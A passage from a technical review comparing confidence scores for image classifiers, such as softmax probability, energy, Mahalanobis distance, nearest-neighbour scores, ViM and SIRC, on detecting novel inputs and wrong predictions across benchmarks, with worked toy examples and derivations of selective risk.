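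| Score | Known against novel | Correct against wrong or novel |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 79.8 | 86.9 |
| Maximum logit | 80.5 | 84.1 |
| Energy | 79.9 | 83.1 |
| Mahalanobis | 64.8 | 65.9 |
| Deep k-NN | 59.3 | 55.0 |

MSP looks 7 points better when the test also counts the network's mistakes as inputs to reject. Yang and colleagues found that MSP and maximum logit ranked the novel images almost identically. Maximum logit scored better in the first column only because it ranked wrong predictions on known classes higher.

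The reply works less well for images with several valid labels. Suppose a photograph shows a desk and a monitor, both ImageNet classes, and the network gives each a probability of 0.5. MSP is then 0.5 although either label would be right, and rejecting the image discards a correct prediction. Chow's rule doesn't cover this case because it assumes that exactly one label is correct.

ImageNet's original labels name only one class per image, so about half of such predictions would count as mistakes and the rejections would seem justified. The AUROC of 60% covers all the multi-label images, whether or not the network named something in the picture, so it doesn't show how many of these confusions would harm a user. The reply works better for a blurred animal that could be either of two breeds, because the network has a real chance of being wrong.

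### Training on outliers, ensembles and density models

A classifier that lacks information about novel inputs can be trained on some. Outlier exposure trains the network to spread its probability evenly over the known classes for every image in a collection of outliers. When Li and colleagues tried it on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, it improved the detection of most novel datasets but not of handwritten digits, which look very different from the outliers used in training. It also reduced accuracy under covariate shift by over 10%, a serious drawback for a system that must label unusual-looking inputs correctly.

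Adding an explicit "other" class had a similar weakness. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". The network recognised bottles and cans as "other" but often failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to the known classes.

Another approach trains several networks and treats disagreement between them as a sign of novelty. Li and colleagues object that disagreement reflects a shortage of training data. As the known data grows, the predictions of networks that plausibly fit it converge, even on novel inputs. In their test with three known classes, more training data made novelty detection by disagreement worse.

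Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026) point out in *Position: Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough* that the size of an ensemble also limits the usual measure of disagreement, which can't exceed the logarithm of the number of networks (1.6 for five). They trained five networks on CIFAR-10 and found that photographs of house numbers didn't systematically cause more disagreement than known images.

Aldomà and colleagues cite Li and colleagues and accept much of their diagnosis, but conclude that a system should also model p_in, the density of the known inputs. Li and colleagues reject that remedy because the odds of novelty also depend on p_out, the density of the novel inputs. In their example, known and novel inputs follow normal distributions with means of 0 and 2 and a standard deviation of 1. Ranking inputs by the true density of the known ones gives an AUROC of 86%. A model that places the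 known inputs infinitely far to the left fits them very badly, but gives 92%, the best possible result.

The distorted model succeeds only because its error is in the direction away from the novel inputs. If their mean were −2, the true density would still give 86%, and the distorted model only 8%. Someone who doesn't know on which side the novel inputs will appear is better off with the true density, because it works reasonably well for both sides, though it isn't the best detector for either.

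Learning a useful density for images is harder. Li and colleagues used the training loss of a Diffusion Transformer, an image generator trained on ImageNet, as the score. This score did fairly well on iNaturalist but failed badly on Textures. The generator could often reconstruct texture images accurately from noisy versions even though it had never trained on them, so its loss on them was low.

### Limits of principle and limits of particular networks

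Part of the argument applies to any network, however large. Training data from the known classes don't determine where novel inputs will lie, so no score fixed in advance can be best for every kind of novelty.

The data don't fully determine what counts as novel either. Yang and colleagues give the example of a classifier trained on dogs and vehicles, which one could equally describe as a classifier of animals and vehicles. A cat is novel under the first description and a shifted known input under the second. The experiment with airplanes, cats and trucks has the same ambiguity. Detecting dogs as novel at close to chance is a failure if the user meant the class to be "cat", but not if "animal" was acceptable. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the user ultimately defines novelty.

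The amount of overlap between known and novel features is a property of the particular network. Rozumnyi and colleagues report the lowest FPR95 that any of 21 post-hoc scores achieved on each network, here in per cent:

| Network | Trained on ImageNet-21K labels | ImageNet-OOD | NINCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | no | 64.1 | 59.4 |
| DINOv2-g | no | 40.7 | 29.3 |
| DINOv3-7B | no | 38.4 | 18.1 |
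| ConvNeXtV2-L | yes | 25.7 | 17.0 |
| EVA02-L | yes | 18.8 | 16.9 |

These figures are optimistic because they use the best score, chosen after the results were known. Even so, DINOv3-7B accepts less than a third as many NINCO images as a ResNet-50, using no labels beyond ImageNet's thousand classes. High error rates on older networks are therefore not evidence of a permanent limit.

The lower figures on ImageNet-OOD are harder to interpret because its images come from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection whose labels helped to train ConvNeXtV2-L and EVA02-L. EVA02-L is only slightly ahead of DINOv3-7B on NINCO but accepts half as many ImageNet-OOD images as DINOv3-7B does, which suggests that it benefits from having learned those classes. Li and colleagues found the same effect among 54 networks. Above about 75% accuracy on ImageNet, pretraining data mattered more than accuracy for detecting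 ImageNet-OOD images, and networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K did especially well.

Classifiers often fail to recognise novel inputs because they lack information about what to look for. SigLIP2-g, which matches images with written names, rejected most of Rozumnyi and colleagues' 655 novel images once it was given the correct class names. Across eight such networks, adding those names reduced the average share of novel images accepted from 77.8% to 13.8%.

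A user can't know the correct names in advance but can guess them. Rozumnyi and colleagues asked a language model to name 20 lookalikes of each known class. Using these names reduced the average to 58.6%, while a list of dictionary words chosen to be unlike the known classes reduced it only to 74.6%. The dictionary list did better on iNaturalist plants, where the networks accepted 1.2% of the novel images with it and 40.4% with the lookalikes.

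## Catching wrong predictions on known classes, in ordinary and changed conditions

When every input belongs to a known class, the task is to separate the classifier's wrong predictions from its correct ones. MSP starts with an advantage here because it estimates the probability that the prediction is right, which is the quantity Chow's rule uses to rank inputs. A feature-based score can do better only if the features contain evidence of mistakes that is missing from the softmax probabilities.

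Heng and Soh (2025) use the Neyman–Pearson lemma in *Know When to Abstain* to describe the best possible score. It is p_c / p_w, or any score that ranks inputs in the same order, where p_c is the density of inputs the classifier gets right and p_w is the density of those it gets wrong. By Bayes' rule, this ratio rises with the probability of a correct prediction, so the lemma is consistent with Chow's rule. MSP is therefore optimal whenever it equals that probability. Mahalanobis distance and Deep k-NN instead estimate how common similar inputs are in all the training data, regardless of whether the classifier gets them right.

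### Why distance can miss a mistake

Many mistakes come from confusing two known classes. A dog that could be a spaniel or a setter has ordinary fur and ears, so its features stay within the main directions of the training data even though they don't identify the breed. The residual is therefore small and doesn't reveal the ambiguity, as with input c in the toy network.

Mahalanobis distance responds to inputs between classes, but just as strongly to inputs on the far side of a class. In the earlier one-dimensional example, two equally common classes have variance 1 and means of 2 and −2. An input at 0 is equally likely to belong to either class, while an input at 4 belongs to the right-hand class with a probability above 99.9999%. Both are 2 away from the nearest class mean, so they get the same Mahalanobis score. If the network's probabilities are right, MSP detects mistakes in this example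 with an AUROC of 96%, and Mahalanobis distance with 90%.

Irrelevant features widen the gap, as they do in novelty detection. With 31 more features that have variance 1 and the same distribution in both classes, MSP stays at 96%, but Mahalanobis distance falls to about 57%.

Nearest-neighbour distance can catch a mistake if training has left a sparse gap between two classes, because an ambiguous input that falls into the gap is far from every training example. In the toy network, c is such an input, with a distance of 0.74. If the classes overlap, the region between them is full of training examples from both, so an ambiguous input there is close to its neighbours. Deep k-NN doesn't use labels, so it can't detect that those neighbours have conflicting ones.

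### The FD-Shifts benchmark

The broadest comparison is FD-Shifts, which Jaeger and colleagues built to test scores from several research fields on one task. Each field had its own tests, which often excluded the other fields' methods. Jaeger and colleagues want tests to use AURC as a common measure and to cover many realistic causes of failure. Their objection to "outlier" labels is especially strong under covariate shift, because no clear amount of blur makes a photograph an outlier, while its predicted label is still either right or wrong.

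The benchmark has six main datasets:

- iWildCam has animal photographs from wildlife cameras, with a second test set from other camera locations.
- BREEDS has ImageNet photographs in 13 broad classes, with a second test set of subclasses absent from training.
- CAMELYON has images of tissue, with a second test set from another hospital.
- CIFAR-100 is tested in its usual form, with corrupted images, and with its classes merged into larger groups. In the last case, training leaves out one class from each group.
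- CIFAR-10 is tested in its usual form and with corrupted images.
- SVHN has photographs of house numbers.

There are 15 types of corruption, such as blur and noise, at five intensities. Other tests use new classes, either from another dataset or held out from training.

Jaeger and colleagues compared MSP, maximum logit and entropy with several scores based on Monte Carlo dropout. They also included ConfidNet and two other methods that learn a confidence score during training. They ran these on small convolutional networks. On a vision transformer (ViT) pretrained on ImageNet, they compared the logit-based and dropout scores with Mahalanobis distance, the only distance score in the study. For the ViT, the AURC multiplied by 1,000 was:

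| Test set | MSP | Maximum logit | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 86.1 | 111 | 188 |
| iWildCam, other locations | 70.6 | 88.4 | 170 |
| BREEDS | 1.89 | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| BREEDS, unseen subclasses | 105 | 120 | 159 |
| CAMELYON | 0.09 | 0.13 | 1.23 |
| CAMELYON, other hospital | 62.5 | 61.0 | 95.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 14.2 | 23.5 | 21.4 |
| CIFAR-100, held-out subclasses | 70.0 | 86.1 | 158 |
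| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 69.0 | 79.0 | 83.4 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 9.77 | 10.4 | 16.0 |
| SVHN | 4.02 | 4.91 | 5.21 |

Mahalanobis distance did worse than MSP in every row. On the held-out subclasses of CIFAR-100, an average of 15.8% of the predictions it accepted were wrong across all acceptance rates, compared with 7.0% for MSP. Maximum logit beat MSP only on tissue from another hospital, and only slightly. Jaeger and colleagues calculated softmax in 64-bit arithmetic, so rounding didn't worsen MSP's results. On the convolutional networks, the three methods that learn a confidence score also didn't consistently beat the softmax scores.

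The size of each gap is less certain than the overall pattern, because AURC depends on the network's accuracy and can vary between training runs. In a separate test of softmax rounding, Jaeger and colleagues report an AURC of 177 for MSP on iWildCam with a ViT, about twice the 86 in the table.

Mahalanobis distance did better when the inputs to reject came from new classes and the test left out the network's mistakes on known ones. On held-out SVHN digits, its AURC was 124, compared with 147 for MSP. On CIFAR-10 images given to a network trained on CIFAR-100, it was 219, compared with 238. But Mahalanobis distance did worse than MSP on held-out iWildCam species, with an AURC of 360 compared with 267.

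The original study did not include energy, Deep k-NN or ViM, so it can't show whether feature-based scores in general are worse at detecting mistakes. Softmax-type scores were also the best at detecting mistakes in a more recent benchmark by Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier.

### Direct tests of Deep k-NN and ViM

Heng and Soh tested Deep k-NN, with length-normalised features, on two ImageNet networks: a ResNet-50 and EVA, a large vision transformer. Besides ordinary ImageNet images, they used mixtures of those images with sketches of the same classes or with heavily corrupted photographs. They also included the logit margin, the difference between the two largest logits, which is LogitGap limited to the top two classes. The AURC multiplied by 1,000 was:

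| Score | ResNet-50, ordinary | ResNet-50, with sketches | ResNet-50, with corrupted | EVA, ordinary | EVA, with sketches | EVA, with corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 96.7 | 234 | 226 | 33.2 | 81.5 | 64.1 |
| Logit margin | 86.1 | 245 | 224 | 23.3 | 59.0 | 55.0 |
| Maximum logit | 127 | 253 | 245 | 45.3 | 103 | 79.8 |
| Energy | 163 | 281 | 278 | 68.2 | 140 | 111 |
| Mahalanobis | 212 | 584 | 583 | 40.1 | 72.6 | 68.0 |
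| Deep k-NN | 288 | 402 | 462 | 40.0 | 71.5 | 67.7 |

On the ResNet-50, Deep k-NN was the worst score for ordinary images. Its AURC was slightly worse than that of a random order, which equals the network's error rate. On EVA, Deep k-NN came much closer to MSP, and both it and Mahalanobis distance beat MSP when the test included sketches. This may be because sketches look unlike the training photographs and the network often mislabels them, so rejecting unfamiliar images also rejects many mistakes. The logit margin still did better than either distance on the test with sketches.

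Energy did worse than MSP throughout, as expected, because it can rate an input highly even when two classes are nearly tied. On EVA, both distance scores beat energy in every test, so someone who compared feature-based scores only with energy on that network would conclude that features are better at finding mistakes.

For ViM, the direct evidence comes mainly from Liang, Peng and Sun (2024), in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*. They tested EVA on ImageNet, an animal classifier on iWildCam, and a language model that predicts star ratings from Amazon reviews. In each case they tested ordinary inputs alone and then mixed in inputs under covariate shift. The AURC multiplied by 1,000 was:

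| Score | ImageNet | ImageNet, with corrupted | iWildCam | iWildCam, with new locations | Amazon | Amazon, with new users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 33.8 | 59.3 | 100 | 101 | 123 | 140 |
| Logit margin | 23.9 | 47.7 | 102 | 100 | 125 | 142 |
| Energy | 69.0 | 111 | 299 | 344 | 128 | 144 |
| Nearest neighbours | 45.8 | 67.8 | 153 | 107 | 182 | 201 |
| ViM | 83.1 | 104 | 157 | 122 | 150 | 167 |

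ViM was worse than MSP in all six tests, though on iWildCam it did much better than the energy score, which is one of its components.

But the test put ViM at a disadvantage. Liang, Peng and Sun wanted scores that don't need the training data, so they fitted ViM to a small sample with five times as many examples as classes. This gave about 5,000 images for ImageNet, compared with the 200,000 that Wang and colleagues used, and 25 reviews for Amazon. Twenty-five examples are too few to estimate the main directions of a feature space with hundreds of dimensions.

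Their nearest-neighbour score also differs from Deep k-NN in measuring distances between logits and using k = 2. Its one notable success was on ordinary ImageNet images, where its accepted predictions had an error rate of 0.99%, averaged over acceptance rates up to 10%, compared with 3.20% for MSP and 0.16% for the logit margin. Traub and colleagues criticise AURC for emphasising the most confident predictions. This emphasis therefore makes the nearest-neighbour score look better overall than it would under a measure that weights predictions more evenly.

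A small experiment by Gogulapati is consistent with this. On CIFAR-10, MSP detected mistakes with an AUROC of 92.3%, while distance to the average features of the predicted class reached 82.2%. A logistic regression on MSP and entropy reached 92.4%, and adding distance lowered this to 88.1%. Adding distance could hurt, even though the regression could have given it zero weight, because the regression was fitted on a sample with only 76 mistakes and maximises likelihood, which doesn't guarantee a better ranking. The experiment used one network and one simple distance, so it is weak evidence about ViM or Mahalanobis++.

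These results also show that MSP isn't the best logit-based score. Liang, Peng and Sun point out that the margin's ranking, unlike MSP's, doesn't depend on the scale of the logits. As that scale grows, MSP's ranking approaches the margin's. Another score divides the largest logit by a measure of the logit vector's length. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) tested this score with a ResNet-50 on shifted versions of ImageNet. On every version, it accepted more predictions than MSP at the same target accuracy. A feature-based score that beats MSP may therefore still be worse than a simple logit-based one.

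### Comparing the predicted class with its rivals

A distance score can use class labels to look for mistakes more directly. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, introduced the Trust Score:

Trust Score = (distance to the nearest example of any other class) / (distance to the nearest example of the predicted class)

Before measuring distances, the full method removes the training examples in the sparsest regions of each class, because these may be outliers. A score below 1 means the input is closer to another class than to the predicted one.

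In the toy network, without that filtering, the Trust Score is 14.2 for b and 1.04 for c. It accepts b, whose features are unusual but clearly belong to the first class, and gives a low score to c, which is about equally far from both classes. The residual instead flags b but not c.

Jiang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a high Trust Score means the classifier agrees with the best possible classifier, and a low one means it disagrees. The theorem therefore doesn't cover mistakes that even the best classifier would make, such as those on ambiguous images.

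In experiments by Jiang and colleagues, the Trust Score found mistakes better than the confidence of neural networks, random forests and logistic regressions on five small datasets with few features. On images, it gave little or no improvement, and they call the CIFAR-100 test "essentially a negative result". On a small dataset of handwritten digits, its advantage shrank as the network became more accurate.

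Heng and Soh's version, Δ-KNN, uses the classifier's mistakes on its own training data. It stores the features of correctly and incorrectly classified training examples separately, then compares the distances to the two groups:

Δ-KNN = log(distance to wrong examples) − log(distance to correct examples)

where each logarithm is averaged over the nearest 25 examples. This approximates the logarithm of p_c / p_w, up to constants that don't affect the ranking. A network that has memorised its training labels provides few wrong examples, so the method needs one that still makes mistakes on its training data or on another labelled set.

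On ordinary ImageNet images with the ResNet-50, Δ-KNN had an AURC of 153, far better than Deep k-NN's 288 but worse than MSP's 96.7. On EVA, Δ-KNN beat MSP, 26.0 to 33.2, but the logit margin was better than both at 23.3. Adding the Mahalanobis version of Δ-KNN to the margin lowered the margin's AURC slightly, from 23.3 to 22.6 on EVA and from 86.1 to 83.3 on the ResNet-50.

Δ-KNN's best result came with a version of CLIP, which matches images with class names. On ordinary ImageNet images, Δ-KNN had an AURC of 46.0, compared with 48.3 for the margin and 90.8 for MSP. The comparison is uneven because Δ-KNN used labelled ImageNet examples and the classifier wasn't trained on those labels. Still, it shows that features can reveal mistakes that logit-based scores miss, at least when the feature-based score uses labelled data that the classifier lacked.

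### Medical images

In medicine, most inputs to a deployed classifier should resemble its training data, so ordinary mistakes matter a great deal. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) compared nine confidence scores on six datasets of tissue slides, kidney cells, abdominal CT scans, chest X-rays, breast ultrasound and retinal photographs. The scores included MSP, the Trust Score, ConfidNet, Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles of networks. They kept the network's architecture and regularisation the same for all methods and judged the scores by AUROC, so that a gain in accuracy wouldn't be mistaken for a better ranking of correct predictions above wrong ones.

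No method consistently beat the softmax score. The Trust Score did well on several datasets but much worse on kidney cells and chest X-rays, where two-dimensional plots of the features showed less clearly separated classes. This fits the idea that nearest-neighbour distances are useful when there is a gap between classes. However, such plots can distort distances, so this evidence is only suggestive.

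Bernhardt and colleagues found AUROCs above 75% on all six datasets, which is useful but far from reliable. At thresholds that kept 80% of correct predictions, a large share of mistakes was still accepted on most datasets. Two other architectures gave the same overall result.

The study mostly covers ordinary conditions, though the tissue slides in its training and test sets came from different medical centres. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, cite another medical benchmark that tested scores under distribution shift and found that none was best in every setting. These results support MSP as a baseline, but a hospital would still need to test it on its own images.

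### How covariate shift misleads both families

The main strength of distance scores is their sensitivity to changes in the features, which helps them detect novel inputs. Under covariate shift, this sensitivity can also make them reject correct predictions. Suppose input b in the toy network is a blurred photograph whose predicted class is still correct. The blur has changed only the third feature, which the last layer ignores, so MSP is unaffected. The residual and Mahalanobis distance both increase, and a threshold on either may reject the prediction.

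MSP fails when the change moves features in a direction that the last layer uses. In the one-dimensional example, suppose a new camera adds 6 to every input. A typical member of the right-hand class moves from 2 to 8, and a typical member of the left-hand class moves from −2 to 4. The network now assigns both to the right-hand class:

| Input | Prediction | Lead of top logit | Distance to nearest class mean |
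|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, at 2 | correct | 8 | 0 |
| Changed, at 8 | correct | 32 | 6 |
| Changed, at 4 | wrong | 16 | 2 |

Neither MSP nor distance ranks both correct predictions above the wrong one. With two classes, MSP increases with the gap between the two logits, so it ranks the wrong prediction above the correct one made in ordinary conditions. Distance ranks the wrong prediction above the correct one made in changed conditions.

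A perfect detector of changed inputs can still be a mediocre detector of mistakes. For example, a network might correctly label 90 of 100 ordinary photographs and 60 of 100 blurred ones. A score that ranks every ordinary photograph above every blurred one, but is otherwise random, has an AUROC of 100% for detecting blur but only 70% for detecting mistakes. Accepting only the ordinary photographs would discard 60 correct predictions and keep 10 mistakes.

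This helps explain why Mahalanobis distance's AURC was more than twice MSP's on the held-out subclasses of CIFAR-100, but only about 50% higher on ordinary CIFAR-100 images. An unseen subclass has unfamiliar features, but the broader label is often still correct.

With the ResNet-50 in Heng and Soh's study, Mahalanobis distance did worse than a random order on a mix of ordinary photographs and sketches, with an AURC of 584 against about 520. The network makes far more mistakes on sketches, so accepting the photographs first would have beaten a random order. Mahalanobis distance must often have accepted sketches before photographs. Short feature vectors could be the cause, since Müller and Hein found that such vectors get small Mahalanobis distances whatever the image shows. Heng and Soh didn't test Mahalanobis++, which removes the effect of vector length.

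Logit-based scores also get worse under covariate shift. On CAMELYON, MSP's AURC with the ViT rose from 0.09 to 62.5 when the images came from another hospital. Much of that rise may come from a drop in the classifier's accuracy.

### Does the prediction survive a small change?

A score can be based on whether slightly changing the input changes the prediction, rather than on distances. Kalita and Singh tested this approach in October 2026, using rotation, brightness, noise, contrast, blur and JPEG compression. For each image, they recorded how often the label stayed the same and how much the top probability changed, then averaged the two into a consistency score. This takes one extra pass through the network for each alteration.

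On unaltered test images, the consistency score detected mistakes less well than MSP in every family of networks tested. For convolutional networks with frozen features, its AUROC was 5.7 points lower, and it needed 8 to 15 times as much computation.

A simple inequality shows why consistency adds so little. Let γ be the logit margin and Δ the vector of changes in the logits when the image is altered. For the label to change, the top logit must fall relative to some other logit by at least γ. If one falls by a and the other rises by b, then a + b ≥ γ. The length of Δ is at least √(a² + b²), and a + b is never more than √2 times that. A label change therefore requires

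γ ≤ √2 · |Δ|

With a margin of 4, for example, the logits must move by at least 2.83. The original output already gives γ, so consistency can add information about a mistake only if |Δ| does. Among images with similar margins, Kalita and Singh found that |Δ| predicted mistakes with an AUROC of just 51.5%.

Consistency helped when the confidence was misleading. On CIFAR-10 images with added noise, it detected mistakes better than the margin did, and its advantage grew as MSP became more overconfident. This advantage did not extend to types of shift absent when the method was fitted.

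The other exception was images deliberately altered to fool the network. At a small attack strength, consistency separated attacked images from clean ones with an AUROC of 83%. MSP reached 37%, below chance, because the network tended to be more confident about attacked images than clean ones. An attacker who knows about the consistency check can evade it, but then succeeds much less often in changing the predicted label.

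Stable predictions can still be wrong. On retinal scans, networks kept giving the same wrong labels after the images were altered, partly because class frequencies differed between the training and test data. Correcting for this difference closed about 40% of the gap between accuracy and consistency.

### An experiment that would settle the question

The evidence against using plain Mahalanobis distance to find wrong predictions is fairly strong. The evidence against Deep k-NN comes from fewer networks, and the evidence against ViM is limited. These tests leave out Mahalanobis++, the strongest distance score in the ImageNet comparisons of novelty detection.

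A fair test would compute every score on the same trained networks. These should include several ResNets and vision transformers trained with different recipes, because Deep k-NN's results changed so much between the ResNet-50 and EVA. ViM, Deep k-NN and Mahalanobis++ should use the full training set, and researchers should choose their settings using only ordinary validation images. The logit-based scores should include the margin and GEN as well as MSP, all computed in 64-bit arithmetic.

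The comparison would use test images from the FD-Shifts datasets and report AUROC separately for ordinary inputs, changed inputs and mixtures of the two. AUROC on a mixture alone may not show whether a score detects wrong predictions or only separates changed inputs from ordinary ones.

The most informative test would adapt Kalita and Singh's comparison of images with similar margins. Researchers would group predictions by their full set of softmax probabilities, or by the best estimate of correctness from those probabilities, and check whether feature distance still predicts mistakes within each group. An AUROC close to 50% in every group would mean that distance adds almost no information to the logits. If the AUROC were clearly higher, a score combining distance and logits, fitted on one set of labelled images, should accept fewer mistakes on new images than the best logit-based score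 at the same acceptance rate.

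## Rejecting mistakes and novel inputs with one score

The user of a deployed classifier wants to reject both misclassified inputs from known classes and novel inputs. Xia and Bouganis judge a score on this joint task by its selective risk, the average loss over accepted predictions.

Let ε be the share of inputs that are novel and a the classifier's accuracy on its known classes. At a given threshold, a score accepts a share C of the correct predictions, a share W of the wrong predictions on known classes and a share N of the novel inputs. An accepted mistake costs β and an accepted novel input costs 1 − β. The selective risk is then

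R = [β(1 − ε)(1 − a)W + (1 − β)εN] / [(1 − ε)(aC + (1 − a)W) + εN]

The numerator adds up the weighted errors, and the denominator is the share of all inputs that the system accepts. When both kinds of error have equal weight, β is ½ and R is half the error rate among accepted predictions. The user can choose β but usually knows little about ε.

Suppose a classifier has 80% accuracy on its known classes, both errors cost the same, and two scores P and Q behave as follows:

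| | Score P | Score Q |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions accepted | 90% | 90% |
| Wrong predictions accepted | 40% | 70% |
| Novel inputs accepted | 40% | 20% |
| Error rate with no novel inputs | 10.0% | 16.3% |
| Error rate with half the inputs novel | 40.0% | 32.1% |

An OOD benchmark would prefer Q, which accepts more of the known-class inputs (86% against 80%) and fewer of the novel ones. For the user, the better score depends on ε. Both scores accept the same number of correct predictions, so the better one is whichever accepts fewer errors. They are equal when

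ε / (1 − ε) = (1 − a)(W_Q − W_P) / (N_P − N_Q)

Here the right side is 0.2 × 0.3 / 0.2 = 0.3, so the order reverses when the share of novel inputs exceeds 23%. If an accepted novel input costs three times as much as a mistake, Q has the lower risk above 8%. The threshold rises to 67% if a mistake costs three times as much as an accepted novel input.

### Why energy won at OOD detection and lost on the joint task

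In Xia and Bouganis's tests, energy behaved much like Q. They trained a ResNet-50 to 81% accuracy on ImageNet-200, a set of 200 ImageNet classes. With iNaturalist plants as the novel images, energy separated novel from known inputs better than MSP did. But when they compared the plants only with known images that the model classified correctly, the AUROC was 94.1% for energy and 94.2% for MSP.

Energy's advantage therefore came from how the two scores treated the network's mistakes. MSP separated mistakes from correct predictions with an AUROC of 90.4%, compared with only 82.1% for energy. MSP gave many mistakes scores as low as those of the plants, which is a disadvantage only when the task is OOD detection.

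Xia and Bouganis repeated the comparison on nine sets of novel images. Four were fairly close to ImageNet-200: similar ImageNet classes left out of training, objects from the Caltech collection, OpenImage-O and iNaturalist. Four were distant: textures, frames from colonoscopy videos, images of tissue, and random noise. The ninth was ImageNet-O. At the threshold that keeps 95% of correct predictions, the share of each group still accepted, in per cent, was:

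| Score | Mistakes | Close novel sets | Distant novel sets | All nine novel sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 52.1 | 44.8 | 37.6 | 43.3 |
| Negative entropy | 54.1 | 40.9 | 30.9 | 38.2 |
| Energy | 69.8 | 46.3 | 17.7 | 35.3 |
| Residual | 96.5 | 93.9 | 64.0 | 79.0 |
| ViM | 78.1 | 59.0 | 15.3 | 38.1 |
| SIRC | 54.0 | 40.1 | 14.8 | 30.1 |

On the close sets, energy and ViM accepted more mistakes and more novel images than MSP, so no mixture of the two would favour them if both kinds of error count equally. On the distant sets, they accepted far fewer novel images than MSP. With these rates, the formula for P and Q shows that energy accepts fewer errors than MSP once distant novel images make up about 14% of the inputs, and ViM does so at about 18%. The two tasks therefore conflict on the distant sets but not the close ones, because energy separates distant images from correct predictions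 better than MSP does.

### SIRC: a softmax score with a penalty for unusual features

The last row of the table is Xia and Bouganis's own score, SIRC (Softmax Information Retaining Combination). It uses a softmax score to find mistakes and adjusts it with a feature score only when the features look unusual. The feature score can be the negative of the residual or the sum of the absolute feature values. Xia and Bouganis assume that the feature score doesn't separate correct predictions from wrong ones but tends to be lower for novel inputs.

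With MSP as the softmax score, SIRC starts from 1 − MSP, the network's own estimate of the chance of a mistake. Let u be the number of standard deviations by which the feature score falls below its mean on known-class data. SIRC multiplies the estimate by a penalty that grows with u:

SIRC = −(1 − MSP) · (1 + exp(u − 3))

The penalty is 1.05 for an input with an average feature score and even closer to 1 for one with a higher score. SIRC therefore ranks most known-class inputs in almost the same order as MSP. The penalty reaches 2 at three standard deviations below the mean and 8.4 at five.

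Solving for MSP gives the decision boundary. If the system accepts inputs with SIRC above −s, it requires

MSP ≥ 1 − s / (1 + exp(u − 3))

With s = 0.3, an input with an average feature score needs an MSP of at least 0.71 to be accepted. An input whose feature score is three standard deviations below the mean needs 0.85, and one five below needs 0.96. On a plot of the two scores, the boundary is S-shaped and nearly vertical wherever the features look normal, so only MSP matters there.

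ViM subtracts a multiple of the residual from the energy score, so its boundary is straight. Each extra unit of residual raises the energy an input needs by the same amount, even within the normal range. Among known-class inputs, the residual varies for reasons largely unrelated to mistakes, and this variation disturbs the ranking. Xia and Bouganis found the same problem when they added a feature score to a softmax score. Giving the feature score enough weight to catch novel inputs made the sum worse at finding mistakes.

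In the toy network, the training residuals are all 0.5, so SIRC needs an assumed standard deviation, say 0.1. Input b's residual of 1.0 is then five standard deviations above the training residuals. SIRC is −0.007 for a, −0.056 for b and −0.50 for c. ViM would reject b first because its features are unusual, while SIRC would reject c first because its label is almost as likely to be wrong as right.

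### How much the feature score adds

The SIRC in the table uses entropy in place of 1 − MSP, with the residual as the feature score. Averaged over the nine sets, its acceptance rate was 13.2 percentage points lower than MSP's for novel images and only 1.9 points higher for mistakes. By the earlier formula, it accepts fewer errors than MSP once novel inputs exceed about 3%.

Entropy alone accounts for 5.0 of those 13.2 points, and the residual for the other 8.2. More than half of the residual's contribution comes from the random noise set, where the share accepted fell from 51.6% to 4.9%. Without the noise images, the residual contributes an average of 3.4 points, and on the four close sets it contributes 0.8.

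SIRC's robustness is a stronger argument for it. The residual accepted 99.6% of the colonoscopy frames, which is worse than chance. Because ViM adds the residual for every input, it accepted 30 percentage points more of these frames than energy did. SIRC accepted only 0.6 points more than entropy did, because it falls back on the softmax score when a novel input's feature score is in the normal range.

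Xia and Bouganis also varied ε and β on mixtures of these images. MSP had the lowest risk when mistakes dominated, either because novel inputs were rare or because mistakes were heavily penalized. In the other settings, SIRC improved on MSP more consistently than energy or ViM did. This held for a MobileNetV2 and a DenseNet-121 as well as the ResNet-50.

### What the best rule looks like

SIRC's formula is a sensible design rather than the solution of an optimisation problem, and the best rule has a different form. Let m be the true probability that the predicted class is right, given that the input is known. Let q be the probability that the input is novel. The prediction is correct only if the input is known and the label is right, so

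chance of error = 1 − (1 − q)m = (1 − m) + qm

The first term is the risk of an ordinary mistake and the second is the added risk from novelty. When both errors cost the same, ranking inputs by this sum gives the lowest selective risk at every acceptance rate. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* derives the rule for general costs, which also adds a term for mistakes to a term for novelty:

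reject when A(1 − m) + B · p_out / p_in > t

where p_in and p_out are again the densities of known and novel inputs, and A, B and t depend on the costs and on how many inputs the system may reject.

The sum matters most for confident predictions on novel inputs. If m is 0.999 and the input has an even chance of being novel, the prediction is wrong about half the time, so it should rank equally with a known input that has two equally likely labels. SIRC multiplies 1 − m, here 0.001, by its penalty, so it gives the prediction that rank only if the feature score is more than nine standard deviations below the mean. If rounding has turned MSP into exactly 1, SIRC is zero and no feature score can lower it.

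The same paper describes a case in which MSP is useless. If all known classes are equally likely for every input, MSP is the same constant whether an input is certainly known or almost certainly novel.

In place of the unknown ratio p_out / p_in, the paper plugs existing feature scores into the rule. It tests the result on a BiT network trained on ImageNet, with half of the inputs novel and each accepted novel input costing three times as much as a mistake. Averaged over eight sets of novel images and over acceptance rates, the risk was:

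| Score | Average risk |
|---|---|
| Energy | 0.241 |
| MSP | 0.233 |
| SIRC with residual | 0.209 |
| Plug-in rule with residual | 0.208 |
| Plug-in rule with feature length | 0.273 |

The plug-in rule with the residual beat SIRC on five of the eight sets but lost clearly on textures and ImageNet-O. With feature length (the sum of the absolute feature values) in place of the residual, it did worse than MSP. In a sum, a poor novelty score can outweigh a good softmax score, while SIRC's product limits the damage. The plug-in rule's theoretically correct form therefore helps little unless the novelty estimate is good.

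### Letting the classifier's errors define what to reject

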